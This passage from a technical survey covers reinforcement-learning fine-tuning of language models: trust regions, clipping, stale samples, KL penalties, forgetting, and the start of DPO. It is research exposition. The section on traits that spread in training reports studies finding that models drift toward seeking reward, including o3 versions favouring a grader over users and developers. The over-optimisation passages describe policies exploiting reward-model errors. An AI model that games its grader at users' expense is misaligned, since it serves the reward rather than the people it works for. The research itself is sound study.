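
This is exact, but it needs responses from the new policy, and nobody has sampled those yet. TRPO replaces it with a surrogate that uses the old policy's responses and corrects only the choice of each next token, through its importance ratio $\rho_t$:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}} \sum_t \rho_t A_t.$$

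At the old policy, the surrogate has the right value and the right gradient. Further away, its error is at most a constant $C$ times the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, so

$$\bar R(\pi) - \bar R(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\geq\; L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the text so far. An update that makes the right-hand side positive is certain to improve the policy. The region in which the surrogate is reliable enough to use is the "trust region".

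Checking the divergence after every possible text is infeasible, so TRPO limits the average divergence instead. This still requires curvature information and a search for the step length, which take a lot of computation for a large model. PPO uses clipping as a substitute, which takes little computation. If the ratios of all possible next tokens stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence at each position would be at most about 0.02. But divergences add up along a response, so over 1,000 tokens the total could still reach about 20.

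### One ratio for the response, or one for each token

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a shorter route, for the common case of one reward per response. The exact way to use old samples is to weight each response's reward by the ratio for the whole response, $\rho(y) = \prod_t \rho_t$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \bar R = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big(R(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \rho(y)\big).$$

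If each token's probability has changed only slightly, write its ratio as $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small. Multiplying out the product gives

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more small changes. Since $\nabla \delta_t = \nabla \rho_t = \rho_t S_t$, where $S_t$ is again the gradient of the token's log-probability, the gradient becomes

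$$\nabla_\theta \bar R \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big(R(y) \sum_t \rho_t\, S_t\Big).$$

This is the token-level policy gradient with a separate importance ratio for each token. It is therefore a first-order approximation to the gradient for whole responses, and the quality of the approximation depends on how far the policy has moved. For a response of 1,000 tokens, small differences add up quickly:

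| Ratio of every token | Exact ratio of the response | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

These are bad cases because every token's ratio moves in the same direction. If each ratio were instead 1.01 or 0.99 at random, the changes would mostly cancel. The response's ratio would typically lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, and the approximation would be accurate to within a few hundredths.

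The exact ratio would remove this error, but it varies so much that the gradient becomes too noisy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track this problem using the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise average. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size of the 100 responses is about 4. Token-level ratios produce much less noise but introduce some bias, which small updates keep small.

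### Software can make fresh samples off-policy

Samples can fail to match the policy even before the first update, because the program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The two programs order their arithmetic operations differently, which can change the results because computers round numbers at each step. Some developers also generate text at lower numerical precision to save time.

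Zheng and colleagues separate this mismatch from staleness by splitting each token's ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{software mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

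Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the generating program computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training program computes it. On the first update after sampling, the second factor is 1 but the first usually isn't.

Mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, so different parameters compute the token's probability. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. Developers can multiply each token's gradient by the mismatch factor, usually capped, or leave out tokens where the factor is extreme. They can also make the two programs calculate the same way, or use a number format with finer rounding in both. For mixture-of-experts models, "routing replay" records which experts handled each token and uses the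 same ones during training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the mismatch factor corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for the probability of having reached the text before it.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a system that has no mismatch between training and inference, and identifies this mismatch alone as a significant cause of collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it, and proposes repeatedly halving the learning rate.

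Another problem is that an update that improves the policy in the training program may not improve the one in the generating program, which produces the text users receive (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*). Their method copies each updated model to the generating program, estimates whether the gap between the two versions has become harmful, and undoes the update if it has. With 8-bit generation and verifiable rewards, it had the best average scores in their tests on Qwen models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

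### What a 30-billion-parameter model needed

Zheng and colleagues tested their account on a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and measured its accuracy on 90 competition problems. They generated text at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit to make the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The basic algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward and multiplied each token's gradient by its importance ratio, capped at 5.

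With one update per batch, this simple policy gradient was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the correction for software mismatch, training quickly collapsed and the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell sharply. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. Routing replay reduced the mismatch without improving the results.

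The team then sampled larger batches and split each one into two, four or eight updates. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or routing replay was left out. Replaying the training program's choice of experts worked better with two updates, while replaying the generating program's choice worked better with four and eight. Both forms of replay alter the policy being optimised, because the current policy might have chosen other experts. But replaying the training program's choice doesn't alter it until the second update on each batch, which may explain why this form worked better when there were only two.

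Once training was stable, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores, so extra updates per batch affected speed and stability more than the final result in these experiments. Only mixture-of-experts models need routing replay. The experiments provide little evidence about how much clipping matters for short chat responses with a learned reward, where errors can build up over far fewer tokens.

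### How much staleness can training tolerate?

The most direct evidence from preference training comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues, who trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label comparisons and judge the final summaries. Each run made 256 updates, but the number of updates between rounds of sampling varied across runs from 1 to 64. At 64, the policy generated new responses only four times.

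PPO's win rate was highest with one update per round and almost as high with two, then fell steadily as the number of updates grew. But at a given KL divergence from the starting model, the win rate was about the same regardless of how stale the data was, so stale data seemed only to slow progress.

Online DPO was the most robust method to stale data. It samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies DPO's loss to the pair. PPO was the best method when fully on-policy, but only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount with 64 updates per round. Sampling two responses does not alone explain this robustness, because a method that imitated the better of two responses was not robust. Larger policies were more robust to stale data, but larger reward models did not help.

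A real asynchronous system can keep the delay to a single update. With this delay, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot by online DPO, using a reward model trained on preference labels from GPT-4o. Asynchronous training took 38% less time than synchronous training, and both models had a 57.2% win rate against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4o. On grade-school mathematics with verifiable rewards, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training, and asynchronous training took 41% less time.

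Taking two or three updates on each batch saved more time and raised the smaller models' win rate for a given number of samples, but the policy moved further from its starting point to reach the same quality.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that smaller steps make older data usable, in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics with verifiable rewards, and varied the learning rate and how many updates passed before the generating machines received new weights. The table shows when the training reward collapsed. The timing was the same for both models.

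| Updates between deliveries | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 updates | 64 updates | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 updates | 64 updates | 160 updates | Stable |
| 32 | 32 updates | 64 updates | 160 updates | 320 updates |

Every run in the table was stable when the product of the learning rate and the time between deliveries was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the time between deliveries therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. This fits the trust-region argument, because the product is a rough measure of how far the policy can move before its samples are refreshed.

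Among the runs that failed, a lower learning rate only postponed the collapse. The number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Some runs improved for a while before failing, so a few hundred good updates are weak evidence that a setting is safe. The exact match between rows overstates the precision, since Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest delivery of weights, and most settings had one run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern, but at a given learning rate its runs lasted twice as long before collapsing.

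Corrections can raise the limit on how stale responses can be. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO degraded as responses grew staler and collapsed when they were 32 updates old, while GAC remained stable. With responses 16 updates old, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GAC averaged 53.7% on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell, and training remained stable with responses 128 updates old. *COPC* (2026) also corrects the critic, because a critic trained on old responses predicts how the old policy would have finished them. It kept its gains with responses 64 updates old and trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

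A stable run can still learn slowly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing older responses into training slows early learning. It traces their age to the time a response takes to generate and the time it then waits for the trainer. Developers can shorten the wait without speeding up generation. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids stale data altogether by overlapping generation and training within a batch but changing the generating policy only between batches.

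All these limits come from mathematics or other reasoning tasks. There is less evidence for preference tuning, though *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports speedups of four times or more on a set of tasks that includes it. The limits also aren't directly comparable with each other, because 16 small updates can change a policy less than two large ones.

### What each method limits

Recent methods disagree about which quantity should stay small.

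| Method | Quantity limited | Effect beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token clipping (PPO, GRPO) | Each token's ratio | The token contributes no gradient |
| GSPO | Average ratio over the whole response | No token in the response contributes a gradient |
| CISPO | Weight on each token's gradient | The token still contributes, with a capped weight |
| BandPO | Each token's ratio, with wider limits for rare tokens | The token contributes no gradient |
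| PPO-OR | Logarithm of each token's ratio | The gradient has already shrunk smoothly to zero |
| EPIC | Average ratio from the start of the response to the token | The token contributes no gradient |

The averages are geometric means. Token clipping, GSPO, BandPO and PPO-OR stop a token's gradient only when it would push the policy further in the direction the advantage favours. EPIC also stops the gradient when the advantage is negative and the average ratio has risen above an upper limit, which prevents extreme ratios from producing huge updates. CISPO caps the weight regardless of the advantage's sign.

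*Token clipping* can miss gradual drift, as when every token in a good 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01. *GSPO*, which the Qwen team introduced in 2025, averages the ratios over the whole response and can detect this drift. But it then discards every token in the response, including early ones whose preceding text has hardly changed in probability.

*EPIC* makes the decision separately at each position. Let $r$ be the ratio for all the text up to and including token $t$, and let $\bar p$ be the geometric mean of those tokens' old probabilities. For a response with a positive advantage, the limit is the value of $r$ above 1 at which

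$$r - 1 - \log r = \frac{t\,\delta}{\bar p}.$$

The left side averages to the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over text of that length. With the published setting $\delta = 0.002$ and $\bar p = 0.8$, only the first 43 tokens of the example response would contribute to the gradient.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested EPIC on the same type of 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with verifiable rewards and eight updates per batch. EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for DAPO, 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO. In a separate comparison, EPIC scored 38.1% without routing replay, while GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit scored 36.8% and 36.4% with the two kinds of replay. The team chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark average, which inflates all the scores. The theory behind EPIC assumes exact advantages for each token, but the experiments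 used the same advantage for every token in a response.

Token clipping can also be too strict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that a fixed limit on the probability ratio gives rare tokens almost no room to rise. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can reach only 0.096 before its gradient stops. Raising the limit for all tokens would make it meaningless for common ones, since a token at 0.8 can rise by at most a quarter before its probability reaches 1. BandPO instead sets a maximum divergence and calculates how far each token's probability could move within it. With TRPO's form of the KL divergence and a maximum of 0.1, a token at 0.08 can rise to about 0.25, and one at 0.80 to about 0.94. BandPO outperformed GRPO on mathematics with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the policy's entropy fell less.

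*CISPO* keeps every token in the update, including rare but useful ones. Zheng and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. Their evidence is that their own algorithm collapsed without clipping, but that run allowed much larger weights than CISPO does, so it did not test CISPO directly.

Only *PPO-OR* comes with a test on human preference data. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, replace PPO's clipped objective with the loss

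$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha - \mathrm{sign}(A_t) \log \rho_t\big)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the PPO-OR loss raises a good token's probability by about 22% and then stops. REBEL's similar stopping point depends on the difference in reward, but PPO-OR uses only the sign of the advantage, so it sets the same target for a slightly good token and a very good one.

Rane and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with three runs per method. The average reward-model score at the end of training was 0.500 for PPO-OR and 0.195 for PPO. The same change did not help GRPO, which scored 0.457 with it and 0.488 without it. The gain for PPO-OR could be partly over-optimisation, because the scores come from the reward model used in training.

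### When clipping matters

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, and it had little effect in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference experiments, which used only two updates per batch. It becomes important when developers make many updates on a batch or train on old responses, especially long ones.

Even then, most tokens may need no limit. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that with 16 updates per batch, 80–95% of tokens still passed its test for being effectively on-policy. But the accuracy of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO fell as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16, so a minority of tokens can do harm. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens with negative advantages that are already much less likely under the current policy than under the old one. By this account, stale responses are still useful for training if the updates from those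 tokens can be suppressed.

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, found that a fixed batch of mathematics responses could take dozens of updates to exploit fully, far more than the usual four or so. Too many updates made probabilities drift and entropy collapse. A tighter KL limit lowered the best score without preventing the decline. They let one copy of the policy move far from its starting point, then trained the original to imitate that copy while staying close to the same starting point. The retrained original performed as well as the copy or better, and diverged much less.

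A single clipping range is hard to choose when a batch mixes fresh and old responses. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow range stops most tokens from contributing to learning, while a wide one allows too large a policy change on the stalest tokens. It therefore adapts the range to staleness.

No clipping range strictly limits how far the policy can move. As Rane and colleagues stress, clipping removes a token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can push its probability further. Song and colleagues' collapsed runs all used GRPO's clipped objective. The learning rate and the age of the samples therefore also need limits. Clipping is also relative only to the policy that generated the batch, so many small updates can still carry the policy far from the reference model.

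## How far should the model move from its starting point?

A policy that moves far from its starting model may produce responses that the reward model overrates, and it may lose abilities that the training doesn't exercise. The KL penalty is the standard protection against both. It also limits how much the policy can improve, and a theorem from November 2026 shows that it can fail to protect the responses that training is meant to find.

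### Where the penalty goes

PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. The log-ratio of policy to reference model works as a penalty in the reward but not in the loss. In the reward, it is a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so a response that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model is reinforced less. In the loss, the log-ratio is differentiated, which gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and this averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A program with this mistake reports the correct KL divergence, but its penalty has no effect on the average gradient. Using half the squared log-ratio in the loss avoids the problem.

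Choosing $\beta$ is awkward because divergence adds up over a response's tokens. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target divergence and automatically adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update to reach it.

### Over-optimisation as a function of distance

Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgement is too expensive to measure thousands of times, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against one of those, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs followed

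$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ for illustration. The gold score is 2.6 at a divergence of 25, peaks at 3.1 near 106, and is back down to 2.0 at 400. Meanwhile the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

Adding a KL penalty left the gold score at a given divergence about the same, so it had roughly the same effect as stopping early. The team warned that this finding could be sensitive to their hyperparameters.

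Later results suggest that divergence from the initial model is a useful gauge of performance within one method but a poor way to compare methods. When Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the staleness of PPO's samples, runs with the same divergence had about the same win rate. But in Hu and colleagues' preference experiment, GRPO diverged much faster than REINFORCE++ and scored no worse. Gao's team had similarly found earlier that picking the best of several samples from the initial model produced far less divergence than reinforcement learning for the same gain.

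A small divergence also doesn't guarantee safety, because divergence is an average. Suppose the reference model would write a piece of nonsense with probability $e^{-50}$, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains about 10 in expected reward with a divergence of only 0.44. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score at a tiny divergence while being no better than the reference model. Bounding the reward model's scores removes this particular danger.

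### Distance and forgetting

Even with a perfect reward, a policy can lose abilities that the reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with different settings, and tested each on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

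The models trained with GRPO learned the new task and kept nearly all their earlier performance. Supervised models that learned the task equally well lost much more, with the largest drop in mathematics. The best predictor of how much earlier performance a model lost was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. This measure is practical because it needs only those prompts, and nobody can list everything a language model could do before training.

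Training language models to convergence many times takes too much compute, so the team also built a toy version. A small network learns to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, and forgetting is measured by how much worse it gets at recognising pictures of clothing. Many output distributions are perfectly accurate at the parity task, and some are much closer to the original network's than others. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), whichever method had trained the network, compared with 71% for the language models.

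In the toy task, one can calculate the perfectly accurate labels that are closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This supports the idea that forgetting depends on how far the network moves from its starting point rather than on the algorithm, but the team could not build such a dataset for language models.

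The divergence that predicted best was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained policy. It averages over the original model's responses, so it is large when the trained policy has become unlikely to write what the original would have written. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which predicted almost as well in the toy task, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

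### Why a policy stays close when it learns from its own samples

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways: the policy generates its own training data, and it learns from failures as well as successes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. A version of REINFORCE that ignored failures behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, an offline method that used failures, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the protection came from training on the policy's own samples.

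Their explanation starts from the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed. With a pass-or-fail reward, this policy is the original model with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If the original succeeds with probability $p$, the policy's divergence from it is $\log(1/p)$, or 1.39 for a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time. They prove that an idealised policy gradient converges to this policy.

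Ordinary gradient ascent only roughly finds the closest successful policy. Suppose a model gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.7. The closest successful policy would keep the two-to-one ratio between the correct responses. But with exact gradients and one adjustable parameter per response, the more common correct response gets the larger push at every step. When accuracy reaches 99%, that response makes up 93% of the correct responses instead of 67%, so the policy has lost variety. It is still fairly close to the starting model, with a divergence of 1.35 against a minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy.

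*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with verifiable rewards. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. GRPO improved performance on the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere. The KL penalty was not the reason, since runs with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0$ had similar gains and losses, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

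One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with the explanation from closeness. They sampled responses from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. Those responses come from exactly the closest successful policy, so this training should have caused little forgetting, but for a similar gain it caused significantly more than GRPO did. Perhaps a network that makes two passes over a finite set of texts at a high learning rate learns those particular texts rather than the distribution they were sampled from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less of the target task. Generating fresh responses at the start of each epoch also reduced forgetting substantially, and it takes much less computation than sampling for every update.

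These experiments all used verifiable rewards, but there is older evidence that preference training can cause forgetting. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public benchmarks after PPO. Ouyang and colleagues tried a larger $\beta$, but this lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better. So training a model on its own samples reduces forgetting but can still cause some, and the KL penalty does not reliably prevent it.

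### Do only a few weights change?

Another way to measure distance is to count the parameters that training changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It had changed only 5–30% of the weights, spread across all parts of the network, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%.

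| Method | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 95.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral, 7 billion | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

DPO learns offline and the others online, so sampling during training can't be the whole explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the weights change little when the training data is close to what the policy already generates. DPO can also meet that condition if supervised fine-tuning on the same data comes first. They also retrained models, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. With DPO, 94% of the weights matched those from the full run, and the test scores were as good or better.

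A more mundane explanation is rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with roughly two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before the stored number changes. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, typical for reinforcement learning, that takes around 60 steps of that size in one direction, even if the optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weight. Without such a copy, each step is lost to rounding. Supervised fine-tuning often uses a learning rate at least ten times higher, so it needs fewer steps. The count also ignored differences of up to $10^{-5}$, so it missed the smallest possible change to any weight below about 0.002.

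Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse, so sparsity could not be related to forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved were poor predictors of forgetting, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 in the toy task. The number of changed weights is therefore some indication of the size of the updates, but a poor guide to what the model has retained.

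Examining the network's internal features may be more informative. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the drift is small and gradual, and mostly affects formatting features in late layers. Steering those features in the original model recovered around 80% of the gain from training. If that holds widely, much of this training brings out what the model could already do.

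### How a fixed anchor can fail

Sampling can only find a good response if the policy still produces it occasionally. Huang and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE can drive the best response's probability almost to zero while the expected reward rises at every step, which they call coverage collapse. Coverage here is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so lower is better.

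The theorem applies to a very simple setting, with one prompt and a softmax policy that has one adjustable number per response. The gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise, and the initial model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a set of rewards for which REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stay there. This holds without a KL penalty and with one of any strength.

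Suppose, for example, that the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a decent one has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 0.4. The other 0.4 is spread evenly over 10,000 bad responses with a reward of 0. The expected reward is then 0.58. The gradient for each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and this mean, which gives 0.084 for the best response and 0.148 for the decent one. The decent response has the larger gradient because it is more probable.

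Each bad response is so rare that its gradient is practically zero. Training can reduce the bad responses' total probability only by raising the logits of the other two responses, mainly the decent one. Raising the decent response's logit takes probability from every other response, including the best one. Once the mean reward nears 0.95, the best response's reward is only about 0.05 above it, and its gradient is that small difference multiplied by its shrinking probability.

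| | Best | Decent | Bad, in total | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Lowest point for the best response, no penalty | 0.00002 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Lowest point for the best response, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Final optimum, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the best response's probability falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50,000. At a learning rate of 0.2, recovery takes several million exact gradient steps. In real training, a batch of 1,000 responses would contain the best one about 2% of the time, so the run would look as if it had converged.

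The penalty helps, but it takes effect too late. For the best response to eventually receive most of the probability, $\beta$ must be small compared with the 0.05 reward gap between it and the decent response. A penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after the probabilities have moved a long way. At $\beta = 0.05$ the effect would be stronger, but the optimal policy would give the best response a probability of only 58%. Dropping the penalty, as many developers do with verifiable rewards, makes the collapse worse.

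The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that they are common, so it doesn't predict what will happen with language models. In a real model, responses also share parameters, so learning about one changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because their construction is so simple, which is a reasonable guess but isn't established by the theorem.

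### Resetting the reference model

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and keep moving the anchor. Each round makes the current policy the new reference model, then trains against it with a large $\beta$. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A hundred rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore end at the same policy as one problem solved perfectly at $\beta = 0.01$, but they reach it gradually. In the example, the probability of the best response rises from 20% to 27% after one round, 45% after ten and 99% after a hundred, and never falls.

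Real training solves each round only approximately, and errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round ends close enough to its optimum, the final policy's shortfall is at most $\beta \log(2C)/t$, where $C$ is the initial model's coverage. On most prompts, every policy during training is also at least half as likely as the initial model to produce an optimal response. For their simplified version of PPO, with rewards and policies that are linear in fixed features, the number of gradient steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, no longer exponentially.

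PPO already replaces the policy in its importance ratios with every batch, but that policy serves a different purpose from the one that anchors the penalty. In this analysis, clipping limits the noise from large ratios, while the penalty makes each round easy to solve. The clipping range should be narrower when the penalty is stronger.

Some developers reset the reference model during training before there was a theorem about doing so. DeepSeek's training procedures include these resets, as does ProRL, a recipe for long training runs. ProRL's developers found that a penalty for moving away from a fixed model can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. The Kimi objective resets the reference implicitly, since its log-ratio always compares the new policy with the latest one.

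### Faulty rewards and stuck policies

The proof assumes that the reward is the true one. With a reward model, the formula above implies a problem. After $t$ resets, the effective coefficient is $\beta/t$, which shrinks towards zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes. Given enough rounds, the policy concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest, which is where over-optimisation is worst.

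Coverage collapse also matters less when the reward is unreliable. The best response in the example leads by only 0.05, which may well be noise if the reward comes from a reward model, so losing that response could even help.

The choice between resetting the reference model and keeping it fixed depends on how far one can trust the reward. When a program checks answers, the main risk is that progress stalls, so resets are probably the better choice. When a reward model judges open-ended writing, a fixed reference model remains a sensible default. A reset is easier to justify there if labellers have just compared responses from the current policy and the developers have retrained the reward model on them, because the reward model has then been trained on responses like those the new reference model produces. It is also useful to keep measuring divergence from the original model, since a penalty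 against a recent policy can stay small while the total divergence grows. This advice is an inference from separate results, because none of the experiments above compares resets with a fixed reference model using human preferences.

### Which traits spread along the way

Two policies at the same KL divergence from the original can have changed in very different ways. For the exact optimum, as $1/\beta$ rises, the share of responses with a given trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. A trait therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany high rewards, whether or not anyone wanted it.

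Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures during actual training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward itself is one such strategy, because a model can work out what the grader rewards in any environment, while a trick for one kind of puzzle works only on that kind. *Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, leads to the same hypothesis that reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

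The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, increasingly favoured their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including the amount and variety of their training, so the failed replication doesn't settle whether variety causes the effect.

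## How do offline methods learn without sampling from the model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known offline method, starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO and RLOO. It uses the objective's closed-form solution to turn policy optimisation into a classification problem on stored comparisons.

### DPO: a reward model made out of the policy

The closed-form optimum gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward instead:

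$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and nobody has to compute $Z$. Put the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum, and let $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a response's log-ratio. What remains of the reward difference is $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's:

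$$\Delta = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l).$$

Putting $\beta\Delta$ into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma(\beta \Delta).$$

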